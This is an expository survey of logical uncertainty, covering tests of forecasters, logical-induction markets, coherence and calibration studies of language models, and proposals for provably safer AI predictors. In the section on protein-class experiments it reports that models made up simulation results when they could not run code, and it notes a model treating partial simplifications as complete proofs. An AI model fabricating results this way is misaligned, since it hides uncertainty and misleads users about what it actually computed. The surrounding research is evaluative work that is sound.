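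A budget limits how much a gambler can win from a cluster of sentences. With $1, a gambler can buy only two shares at 50 cents each, and at best double its money, even if the cluster contains a billion copies of the sentence. The market maker from LIA can use this limit to guarantee a bound on every trader's winnings. Suppose the reasoner knows the tester's 1,000 traders, their orders vary continuously with the prices, and none can lose more than $1. The reasoner chooses prices at which all the traders together gain at most one cent over the whole test in any plausible world. One trader can then win only what the other 999 lose, plus a cent, so no trader ends up with more than $1,000.01, however late the answers arrive.

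Finding the prices can be easy if the traders bet on one new sentence a day and hold their shares until it is settled. The reasoner can start at 50 cents, then raise the price if the traders' combined order is to buy and lower it if the order is to sell, halving the range of possible prices each time.

### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

That reasoner only balances orders, so it passes the test without considering what any sentence means. Statisticians and economists have found that many tests of forecasters have this problem. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) describes a 1998 result by Dean Foster and Vohra. A forecaster that knows nothing about the weather can choose its forecasts partly at random so that, with high probability, they are well calibrated whatever the weather does. Without the randomness, the weather could contradict every forecast,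 as the sentence about its own price does.

*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) extended this to every test that rarely fails a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who chooses the weather to make the forecaster fail. If the opponent had to announce the probability of every sequence of wet and dry days in advance, the forecaster could copy those probabilities and pass with a probability of, say, 95%. A minimax theorem shows that the order of announcement doesn't matter as long as both sides may randomise. The forecaster therefore has a random strategy that passes with 95% probability against every sequence. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) concludes that tests of this kind have essentially no capacity to reject a strategic expert.

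*A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) reports that some tests resist manipulation if the tester can also see what the forecaster would have predicted after events that did not happen. A different history of answers would be impossible in mathematics, but a program like LIA accepts any list of published sentences, so a tester could give it an invented list and see whether it learned the patterns there too.

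Fortnow and Vohra limit the forecaster's computing time instead. Given a forecasting program, they construct a sequence of outcomes, each of which the program gave a probability of at most 50%. After 20 outcomes, the program has given the sequence a probability of less than one in a million. If the sequence occurs, their test fails any forecaster who gave it a probability below a threshold such as 5%. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities would fail less than 5% of the time, because they fail only when a sequence with a true probability below 5% occurs. The test takes only polynomially longer to run than the program, and a version of it fails all programs with the same time limit.

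Another of their tests uses outcomes that spell out a number followed by its prime factors. It fails a forecaster who, after seeing the number, gave the correct factors a probability below 5%. The factors are quick to check, but a forecaster who could pass whatever the number was could also factor it, by drawing guesses from the forecast probabilities until one worked. On average, at least one guess in 20 would be right. Fortnow and Vohra thought such a forecaster very unlikely, since commercial cryptography relied on factoring being hard. They concluded that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to practical forecasting programs.

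Their reply is less helpful for logical uncertainty. The true probability of a mathematical claim is always 0 or 1, so a guarantee that a test won't fail the true probabilities protects only forecasters who already know the answers. A sensible reasoner who can't factor a large number gives the correct factors a tiny probability, and so fails the factoring test.

A fair test of a bounded reasoner must restrict the traders to patterns that the reasoner has time to find. The reasoner may then have time to anticipate every trader, so it can pass by balancing their orders. Passing against ten crude traders means very little, but a reasoner that passes against a million varied ones has learned whatever they could have exploited, even if it only balanced their orders.

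### Outcome indistinguishability

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) uses programs called distinguishers instead of traders. In its main example, a medical board audits a program that predicts whether patients will survive for five years. The board sees a patient's file with an outcome attached, which is either what really happened or the result of a coin toss weighted by the predicted probability. The predictor passes if, for every distinguisher in a chosen class, the frequency of "yes" outputs differs by at most ε between the two cases.

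The definition allows outcomes fixed in advance, so it can apply to mathematics. If half the answers to a set of questions are "yes" and no efficient program can identify which, a predictor that always assigns 50% passes. A predictor that assigns 10% to each of a set of claims, 20% of which are true, fails if ε is below 0.1, because a distinguisher that outputs "yes" for every true claim does so for 20% of the real outcomes and 10% of the simulated ones.

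How hard it is to pass depends on what the board can examine. In the table, s is the size of the largest distinguisher, q is the number of predictions it may request, and d is the length of a patient's file in bits. The sizes listed omit constant factors, including those in the exponents.

| What the board can examine | Size of a predictor that can pass |
|---|---|
| Files and outcomes, with or without the predictions for those patients | s/ε² |
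| Also predictions for any other patients it asks about | s × q^(1/ε²) |
| Also the predictor's code | d^(2^(1/ε²)) |

None of these sizes depends on how complicated the real process is. If ε is 0.1 and the board can make ten requests, the predictor may have to be about 10^100 times as large as the distinguisher.

Requests make such a difference because the board can use the predictor's easy answers to check its hard ones. Suppose the predictor has to count the groups of mutual friends in a network. If it has to get groups of three right, the board can use those answers to check its answers for groups of four, and then use those to check groups of five. Each check takes little computation, but the predictor has to do harder and harder computations. If counting these groups is as hard as computer scientists believe, no fixed polynomial in s and 1/ε bounds the size the predictor needs. Dwork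 and colleagues therefore argue that auditors should be able to query a risk-prediction program, not just see its past predictions.

For any finite class of distinguishers, some program meets the standard. A tester who can draw questions at random and get the answers can detect a breach from a finite sample with high confidence, though not certainty. The standard's weakness is that ε limits an average over all questions. If the predictor gives a 10% probability to a group of claims that come true 20% of the time, but the group makes up only one claim in 100, the error averages out to a tenth of a percentage point. The predictor can then pass with ε set at 1%.

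### Optimal polynomial-time estimators

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, also uses random questions but compares a program directly with its rivals. The paper starts with a car whose number plate is 7614829. A friend, no better at mental arithmetic than you, offers odds of 10 to 1 that the number is composite. About 6% of numbers of this size are prime. This one isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the probability to 0.06 × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4, or about 22%. Betting on prime breaks even at 9%, so the bet is worth taking. You would lose, because the number is 271 × 28,099, but the decision would still have been sensible.

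Kosoy's formal definition assumes a random source of questions for each size k. A polynomial-time program is optimal if no other polynomial-time program has a mean squared error lower by more than a negligible amount, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in k. An optimal program's estimates behave much like ordinary probabilities. Under suitable conditions, they are well calibrated and add up correctly, and any two optimal programs for the same questions agree closely on average. Optimal programs can also meaningfully answer some questions about what would follow from a false claim, provided the claim is hard enough to refute, and logical induction has no comparable guarantee.

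An optimal program doesn't always exist. Under a looser definition of "negligible", Kosoy constructs one for problems where a program can efficiently generate random questions along with unbiased estimates of their answers. This program tries every program up to a certain length on many generated questions and uses the one with the smallest squared error. The construction needs either a small amount of stored advice or a generator that works without advice.

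If there is only one yes-or-no question of each size, such as whether digit number Ack(k,k) of pi is a 7, presumably no polynomial-time program can meet the definition. An optimal program also has to match competing programs that receive a little advice for each k, and one bit is enough to supply the answer. It would therefore have to be almost exactly right about every digit, so a sensible estimate of 10% doesn't qualify.

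Finite tests can't show that a program violates this standard, because the permitted error can be large at any particular size. A tester can still choose a size and compare the program's errors with a rival's on a sample. Proving that a program is optimal is usually much harder, because it requires showing that no efficient program does better.

### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld and colleagues' criterion for choices, and the auction that meets it, also avoid a problem with regret bounds. Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed payment of 0.5, or an option that pays 1 if the agent's program takes the 0.5 and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that always takes the 0.5 seems to miss out on another 0.5 every time, but if it switches, it gets nothing. No agent that chooses without randomness can have low regret here, whereas an agent that meets the criterion learns to take the 0.5 almost always.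 Randomising would make low regret possible, but Oesterheld and colleagues consider it implausible to require randomising, partly because minimising regret can reduce the rewards an agent gets.

Their criterion applies only in the long run, so no finite record can violate it. However, the auction also gives a finite bound. In each round, every hypothesis receives a small allowance to bid with. In one of their examples, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. The agent's total estimates can exceed its total rewards by at most the total allowance given out so far. In the example, this bound is about 12.3 after 1,000 rounds, or 0.012 per round, and a tester can check whether the agent stays within it.

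Good advice may take much longer to be followed. A hypothesis can't bid more than it has, and the tenth on the list receives an allowance of only 1/(100n) in round n. Unless it first wins some auctions with lower bids, it needs nearly 10^26 rounds to accumulate enough to bid 0.6. A designer who knew which hypotheses were promising could put them first or set larger allowances.

### Heuristic arguments and the sampling benchmark

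The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, studies estimates that rest on arguments weaker than proofs. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start by assuming that two quantities are independent unless someone gives an argument that they aren't. If A holds for 10% of inputs and B for 20%, the default estimate is that both hold for 2%. If someone then shows that B holds whenever A does, the estimate rises to 10%. They look for a general method, called a heuristic estimator, for revising estimates in response to such arguments. Their main open problem is whether any heuristic estimator can accept the intuitively valid arguments without also accepting spurious ones.

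*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Logical inductors satisfy a similar rule in the limit. But a tester can't determine from a list of desirable properties how accurate an estimate should be on a given day.

In 2025, ARC adopted a more concrete goal, which its paper *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding the outputs of neural networks. The underlying conjecture is called the matching sampling principle. *Low probability estimation* explains that for any quantity random sampling can estimate, some algorithm that exploits the structure of the problem should do at least as well. Sampling is a useful benchmark because its accuracy is known in advance, as with the opinion poll described earlier. A tester can give a rival method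 the same amount of computation, then use a much larger sample to see which estimate was closer.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) meets this benchmark for one class of MLPs, which are simple neural networks in which each layer feeds into the next. The networks in this class have many units in each layer, and their weights are drawn at random instead of learned. The paper leaves open whether any method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit, or when the width stays fixed and the required accuracy keeps increasing. Trained networks are a further challenge, and a method for them would probably need the training history to identify the relevant structure.

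The benchmark applies only to averages over many cases. Sampling even numbers below a billion can estimate the proportion that are the sum of two primes. But Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and no sample gives a known margin of error for whether that is true.

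## Measured coherence and calibration of language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will give a probability for almost any claim when asked. A tester can therefore collect a list of these probabilities in minutes and run finite tests on it. Most tests so far have used questions about future events, and very few have used mathematics.

### Betting against inconsistent answers

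*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) looks for conflicts between a model's answers to logically related questions, and scores every kind of conflict by the profit a trader could make from it. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr had looked for such conflicts in 2023 and found that GPT-4 contradicted itself even about a claim and its negation, but they scored each kind differently.

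The researchers took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and used a language model to write another 1,000 from news articles. All of them concerned events after the tested models' training data ended. GPT-4o then combined the questions. For example, it could combine a question about a US law with one about a Canadian policy to ask whether both would happen. A model rated how relevant the combined questions were to each other, so that the test didn't pair unrelated topics. Another check discarded combinations with the wrong logical structure. Each forecaster then answered every question separately.

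The answers had to satisfy ten rules, including the usual ones for negations and conditional probabilities.

Suppose a model gives 70% to a question and 40% to the same question in different words. To keep the trader's profit finite, Paleka and colleagues use a market maker that changes its price as the trader buys or sells. A trader who moves a price from p to q earns ln(q/p) dollars if the claim is true and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) dollars if it is false. The trader's best plan here is to move both prices to 55.5%:

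| The claim is | Earned by moving 70% to 55.5% | Earned by moving 40% to 55.5% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | −23.2 cents | 32.7 cents | 9.5 cents |
| False | 39.4 cents | −29.9 cents | 9.5 cents |

Paleka and colleagues count a set of answers as a violation if the guaranteed profit is at least 1 cent. A trader can make about that much if the model gives 50% to a claim and 60% to its negation. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. If the model gives 89% to a claim and 1% to its negation, the total is also ten points away from 100%, but the trader makes almost 6 cents.

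On the questions from forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model that reasons at length before answering, broke the negation rule 58% of the time and gave noticeably different answers to equivalent questions 56% of the time. It broke the rule for "A and B" 24% of the time, but that rule is easier to satisfy because it only requires the answer to fall within a range.

The study measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always gives 50% scores 0.25. Across the forecasters tested, violations of the rule for conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. Violations of the negation rule predicted the Brier score much less reliably, with correlations of 0.60 and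 −0.36 respectively.

Some of this correlation arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. But error rates on a general knowledge test had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores, so the conditional rule seems to measure something more specific than general knowledge. The sample of forecasters was small, and Paleka and colleagues left out any that did worse than always predicting 50%.

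They also tried to repair a model's forecasts by replacing its answers with the prices the trader would move them to, such as 55.5% in the example. This made GPT-4o-mini more consistent on the rules used for the repair, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other rules or the accuracy of its forecasts.

### Testing every relation at once

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) checked whether all of a model's answers could come from a single set of coherent probabilities. They showed 15 models a stock's daily returns over the previous 60 trading days. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 combinations of ranges that are neither impossible nor certain, each in a separate chat.

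A computer can quickly find the bets with the largest guaranteed profit when there are only four possible outcomes. Even the largest set of questions, which covered four days, had only 256.

The score is the guaranteed profit per dollar of total stakes, where a bet's stake is the amount its shares would pay. In one case, a model gave 40% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges, which add up to 78.33%, but gave 81.67% to the combined range. A trader can buy a third of a share in each separate range and sell a third of a share in the combined range, for a sure profit of 1.1 cents. The score also measures how far the prices are from coherence. In this case, raising the first two probabilities by 1.1 percentage points and lowering the third by the same amount would remove the conflict.

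The results, published in September 2026, include models from the GPT-5.6, Claude 5 and Gemini 3.5 families. The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so accuracy varied little despite a hundredfold difference in coherence. Daily stock returns are hard to predict, so skill can improve the scores only slightly.

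Small changes to the question could make a model's answers much less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar tested this on GPT-OSS-120B, one of the most coherent models. Its answers became less coherent when the person asking mentioned having had coffee that morning, and much less coherent when they mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Instructions on how to make the forecast also reduced coherence.

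Averaging five answers to each question reduced the conflicts only slightly, because 95% of the answers were the same all five times. The conflicts were therefore mostly systematic. Asking all 14 questions at once almost eliminated them.

Filbry, Melo and Gal found a similar effect in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026). They gave three models 30 sets of related forecasting questions. When the models answered each question in a separate chat, almost every combination of model and rule produced conflicts in more than half of the sets. When the models answered a whole set in one chat, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave conflicting answers in three of the 30 sets, and Google's smaller Gemma 4 31B did so in one.

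A model that can see its earlier answers can adjust later ones to match. This shows that it can apply the laws of probability, but not that its first answer was sensible. People who ask related questions in separate chats may still get probabilities that a trader could exploit.

Coherent answers can be completely wrong. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who was certain every stock would rise by exactly 150% would pass their test. But the test doesn't require knowing the outcomes, so they could use it on forecasts of daily returns two, five and ten years ahead, where they found average profits of 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar. A tester could use it on unproved mathematical claims in the same way if the logical relations between them were known.

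### Predictable changes of mind

A model's answers may be consistent with each other at one moment and still change unreasonably over time. A Bayesian can't expect its probability for a claim to rise or fall on average, which statisticians call the martingale property.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested language models for this property on artificial data, such as series of yes-or-no outcomes. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), the models violated it. The newer paper applies the test to a model's probabilities for a list of possible answers and tracks how they change as the model reads its own earlier output.

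He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, came closer to testing logical uncertainty. They had models reason in writing before reaching a conclusion, without looking up new evidence, so any change in a model's belief had to come from the reasoning itself. GPT-4o rated how strongly each step expressed a belief.

The researchers then measured how well a model's starting belief predicted the change that followed. A score of 0.1 means that if one belief starts 20 percentage points higher than another, it rises by two points more on average (or falls by two points less). For a Bayesian, the score should be about zero.

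He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with three different prompts and three kinds of question. The scores were positive in 51 of the 54 combinations, so the models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts of events, 0.086 for decisions on whether to accept scientific papers, and 0.103 for questions about contested opinions. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, none of the 18 scores differed clearly from zero.

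A positive score could mean that the models were too cautious at the start or too confident at the end. On forecasting questions, higher scores went with worse accuracy, which suggests that overconfidence was the problem. At a score of about 0.04, the forecasts were worse than always saying 50%. The measure also misses some predictable changes. A model that always raised its probability by five points, whatever its starting belief, would score zero.

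Researchers can also compare a model's change in belief with the change that Bayes' theorem requires. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested five model families and reports that the two are more strongly correlated in larger and more capable models. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that the correlation weakens as long games go on. Correlation doesn't measure whether the changes are the right size, so a model that always moved half as far as it should could still have a perfect correlation.

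*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much money a model could lose through such violations. Suppose a model assigns a claim a probability of 30% today, but its own predictions imply that this probability will average 40% after the next observation. A trader can then guarantee a profit of up to 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, of the model's initial wealth. The paper also provides a coherence test that remains valid whenever the tester stops it. Its experiments cover approximate Bayesian methods, not language models. In them, incoherence affected which data a model collected, but how harmful that choice was depended mainly on the model's accuracy.

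### Probabilities that only need calculating

Filbry and colleagues also tested models in invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gave the starting probability of each class and the chance of each experimental result. A model chose experiments, saw the results, and updated its probabilities for the classes. It didn't know which class was correct, but the right probability for each class followed from the information it had, so any uncertainty about those probabilities was logical.

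Five models did this without written reasoning, in 40 runs each. By the end, they gave the correct class a probability that was on average more than 30 percentage points lower than that of an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. Three of the models could also reason before answering, which brought their probabilities very close to the correct ones. Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal Bayesian throughout.

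In a harder version, no simple formula gives the correct probabilities, so the practical method is to run a simulation. The models recognised this, but when they couldn't run code, they sometimes made up simulation results and based their answers on them. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

This suggests that extra computation can greatly reduce a model's logical uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the model gives sensible probabilities when it can't finish a calculation. Making up the missing results is a particularly bad response because it hides the uncertainty from the user.

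### Conjectures that a model expected to solve

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that scores the probabilities language models give for unproved conjectures, or for statements whose truth is too hard to compute, such as those about remote digits of pi.

The closest evidence concerns whether a model can predict its own success. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures, each of which it believed it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. The conjectures were in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved shapes. The model gave its probabilities on August 12, 2026, and worked on the problems until September 1.

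The researchers excluded eight conjectures that someone had already settled and five with faulty statements. The model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 of the remaining 87. It solved nine. The proofs were checked in Lean, but some assume geometric facts that Lean's library doesn't yet contain.

| Model's stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
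| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0 |

The model's Brier score was 0.351. It would have scored 0.25 by always assigning 50%, and about 0.09 by always assigning 10%. A trader who knew the true success rate and could bet at the model's average price of 62 cents would need about eight bets to multiply their money by 100. The same gain took 104 bets in the earlier example, where the reasoner assigned 10% and the true rate was 20%.

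The probabilities were still useful for choosing problems. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given a probability of at least 75%, but only 5 of the other 70. Khaitan and colleagues found that it often treated a plausible way of simplifying a problem as a complete solution. On the problem it rated at 90%, it got stuck on inequalities.

The design may have exaggerated the overconfidence. The model had to find 100 problems that it rated at 50% or more, which could have led it to inflate its estimates, and it probably picked many problems whose difficulty it had underestimated. But overconfidence is common in language models. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that it can get worse after reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful outputs.

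These results don't show how well the model judges whether a conjecture is true. A proof and a disproof both counted as success, so the model could have been sure a conjecture was true and still given itself only a 50% chance of settling it.

There is now plenty of material for such a test. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) reported in August that language models had settled 147 of 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, with a budget of $50 per attempt. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists better-known problems, including the Chudnovsky conjecture, which was proved with the help of AI, and the planar Berenstein conjecture, which turned out to be false. A mixture of true and false conjectures is useful because a model can't do well by always answering "true". But newer models may have been trained on the answers, so a tester would need an older model or probabilities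 recorded before the answers were known.

### What people predicted

Some human forecasts predate the recent wave of AI proofs. In Metaculus' *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true*, 63 forecasters gave a combined probability of 92% in late 2024 that the hypothesis would be proved true if anyone settled it by 2100. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof in November 2026 confirmed what mathematicians had widely assumed for decades. The forecasters favored the correct outcome, but a single result can't show whether 92% was a better estimate than 80% or 99%.

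Forecasts of when a proof would arrive were much further off:

- In November 2025, the Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was December 2059, based on 21 forecasters for a group of problems.
- In October 2025, traders in Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* gave 86% to "no proof" and 8% to a proof by humans and AI together. The market required publication in a prestigious journal, which takes longer than finding a proof.
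- A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035, according to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Forecasts about AI and mathematics in general were also rising before then. In Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, traders raised the probability for "before 2027" from 13% in December 2025 to 29% by April 2026.

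Forecasters were thus nearly right about whether the Riemann hypothesis was true but expected the proof decades too late. Judging whether a conjecture is true is a different skill from predicting who will settle it or when, so a language model's poor record at predicting its own proofs is weak evidence about how well it judges what is true.

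## Proposals to hold AI systems to such a standard

Nobody designed today's language models to meet a standard for logical uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". Other researchers have since proposed training an AI system towards an ideal, or proving limits on the harm it can do. A designer could also run the system's forecasts through a market like LIA's and rely on the market's prices.

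### A stand-in for the perfect reasoner

Game theory and economics usually assume that agents know every logical consequence of what they know. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest using logical inductors in place of these agents. In a talk on their work, Andrew Critch explained why such a model matters for AI. People who want to reason about a highly capable system before it exists have no source code to study, so they assume that it roughly obeys some theory. They can use rational choice theory for its actions and probability theory for how it learns from evidence, but Critch's slide named no theory, only question marks, for how its beliefs change as it computes.

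A logical inductor fills this gap only for questions about the long run. Someone who models an AI system as a logical inductor can predict that it will eventually expect the slow program to print 0, 1 or 2, but not whether the system will do so before its owner switches it off.

It's also unclear why a real system would resemble a logical inductor. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives a common defence of a related assumption, that agents maximise some measure of value. An agent with inconsistent preferences loses money to anyone who exploits them, so competition may favour consistent agents. Competition could similarly favour systems with consistent probabilities, but only where someone can profit from a system's mistakes.

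### Agents that have to predict each other

Levine suggests a more specific use, for programs that can read each other's source code. Suppose two such programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program called FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one.

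Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Let S be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". Peano arithmetic can prove that if S has a proof, both programs will find the proof they need and cooperate, which makes S true. By Martin Löb's theorem, whenever Peano arithmetic proves "if S has a proof, then S", it also proves S. A proof of S therefore exists, and both programs find it.

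FairBot cooperates only if it has a proof that its opponent will cooperate. An agent that meets an unfamiliar program may have to decide before it finds a proof, and Levine points to logical induction as a way to give it graded confidence. The agent could assign a probability to the sentence "the opponent cooperates" and act on that.

This gives up FairBot's main protection, which is that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects, as long as Peano arithmetic proves only true facts about the programs. An agent that cooperates whenever the price is above 90 cents could cooperate with a defector in up to one in ten of those cases, even if the prices were perfectly calibrated. A logical inductor is calibrated only in the long run, over an endless series of opponents, so the agent has no guarantee about the first one it meets.

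An opponent could also base its move on the agent's price, for example by cooperating only if the price is below 50 cents. This is another form of the self-referential sentence discussed earlier. Against a series of such opponents, a logical inductor's price would settle near 50 cents, which wouldn't help predict their moves.

### A predictor trained towards the Bayesian ideal

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design called Scientist AI, in which a neural network gives probabilities for statements in ordinary language, mathematics or code. Training pushes these towards the probabilities an ideal Bayesian would calculate from a broad prior and a fixed dataset. A separate guardrail withholds any answer whose release would raise the probability of a specified harm too much, according to the network's own estimate.

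The data and starting assumptions determine the ideal probabilities, so any uncertainty about those probabilities is logical. "The ideal probability of this harm is below 1%" is a mathematical claim, although the network usually has too little compute to settle it. The system can improve on a quick guess by considering intermediate statements, such as a sketch of a proof, and averaging its answer over the cases where they are true or false.

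Bengio and colleagues want above all to avoid confident mistakes. With a tolerance of 10%, the network fails on a question if it assigns a probability above 95% when the ideal answer is below 90%, or below 5% when the ideal answer is above 10%. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training, but the proof assumes that the network's answers converge to the ideal ones on almost all the questions it will meet. Every failure is an error of more than five percentage points, so the result follows almost directly from that assumption. The assumption doesn't specify how fast the answers converge, and they leave measuring the uncertainty that results from limited computing to future work.

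A network that assigns a probability of 10% to each possible value of an uncomputed digit of pi rightly doesn't count as overconfident at this tolerance, even though the ideal probabilities are all 0 or 1.

The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous network, meaning one that would raise the odds of the harm beyond a set limit even with the guardrail in place. It groups networks by how well they score on the training objective. If at most one in a billion randomly initialised networks in any group is dangerous, and training makes dangerous networks at most 1,000 times more common within a group, the chance that training produces one is at most one in a million. The proof is a short sum over the groups. The bound depends on these two numbers, and nobody can compute either directly.

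Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous networks are rare because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users by getting 100 messages to each past the guardrail. If 1% of networks would mistakenly let any given message through, and the mistakes were independent, only one network in 10^20,000 would let all 10,000 through. They offer the figure as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a network's mistakes often have a common cause. If a single misunderstanding of how people express distress caused all 10,000 mistakes, and 1% of networks had it, then 1% of networks would let every message through.

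Some of their assumptions are much easier to check than others:

| Assumption | How someone could check it |
|---|---|
| Each training record is either a verified fact or a note of who said what | Inspect the records |
| Training never rewards the network for the effects of its answers | Read the training code, since the network's answers are unlikely to reveal a breach |
| The network understands statements as people intend them | Compare its answers to paraphrases, translations and contradictory statements |
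| Its answers converge to the ideal ones | No direct check, because the ideal is too hard to compute |
| Dangerous networks are rare in every group | Search for them, which can refute the assumption but not confirm it |
| The ideal predictor would itself be safe behind the guardrail | Analyse each harm and each planned use separately |

An auditor with access to the data and code could therefore check how the designers built the system, but not how far a particular probability is from the ideal. The theorem also does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

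### Guarantees that depend on a world model

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches with three parts: a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that, according to the model, the system meets the specification. The guarantee can be a limit on a probability, such as at most a one-in-a-million chance of overloading a power line.

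These approaches don't require the system's own beliefs to be coherent. A controller with absurd beliefs can pass if the proof covers everything it can do. But the world model has to represent uncertainty correctly. If it leaves out a way for the power line to fail, the line can still fail that way even though the proof is valid.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) shows what this can require in practice. Suppose an agent leaks a file only if two checks both fail. The first fails to recognise the file as private 10% of the time, and the second fails to recognise the recipient as an outsider 5% of the time. The risk of a leak is 0.5% if the failures are independent, but 5% if the second check fails only when the first does. The paper's method doesn't assume independence, so it has to allow for a 5% risk.

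Finding the highest risk compatible with a list of probabilities is closely related to the NP-complete problem of testing whether the list is coherent. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* uses a polynomial-time approximation that tracks how pairs of events vary together. If the input probabilities are right, the approximation can overstate the risk but not understate it.

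World models learned by neural networks are harder to trust than the simplified linear models engineers have long used for physical systems, because engineers could calculate limits on a linear model's error in advance. According to *Reduced-Order Models* (2026), no accepted method does this for neural models. The paper argues that an operator who puts a model in charge of critical equipment needs to know beforehand when the model will be wrong, and that good average accuracy doesn't show this.

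Two recent papers offer partial solutions. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) tries to identify the parts of an agent's internal world model that its behaviour reliably supports, so that one weak part needn't discredit the rest. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a symbolic version of their world model as they learn, so that a verifier can analyse it.

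The British government's research agency ARIA has put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams are working on quantitative guarantees for uses such as healthcare and infrastructure. One project would coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid. David Dalrymple, a programme director at ARIA and a leading advocate of guaranteed safe AI, doubts that the science needed to assure reliability will be ready in time. In Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, he says the next best thing is to control and limit the damage.

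### Making an AI system one trader among many

A designer could build the standard into the way people use an AI system's forecasts, instead of proving that the system meets it or testing whether it does. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their method works with any list of traders that a program can generate. They don't suggest including an AI system as a trader, but doing so would be simple. For each claim, the AI gives a forecast f, and a short program turns this into an order for f − p shares at price p. The user relies on the market's price instead of the AI's forecast.

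In principle, LIA's list already includes a trader based on any fixed language model. But if the model has a trillion weights of 16 bits each, the trader's position on the list is a number with nearly five trillion digits. The trader joins the market only on the day with that number, so the designer would have to move it to the front of the list.

Suppose the AI is trader 1 and is never more than $1 down. By the earlier calculation, its winnings stay below $12. If its forecasts are well calibrated and the market's price differs from a forecast by 20 points, the AI trades a fifth of a share and makes 4 cents on average. The market can therefore differ from the AI by that much on at most about 300 questions before the AI reaches the $12 limit. If the AI's forecasts are bad, it loses money and its influence shrinks.

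Other traders, such as one that checks whether the prices of a claim and its negation add up to $1, can correct the AI without knowing the subject. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this one of the main advantages of traders over forecasters, since each trader can contribute one small piece of logical knowledge. The market as a whole meets the criterion regardless of what is inside the AI, so nobody has to understand the network.

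The costs are considerable:

- **Good forecasts get diluted.** In the earlier example with two traders, let the AI be the one that says 90% and a crude rule the one that says 30%. The market's price is 70 cents until the crude rule runs low on money, even if the AI is right.
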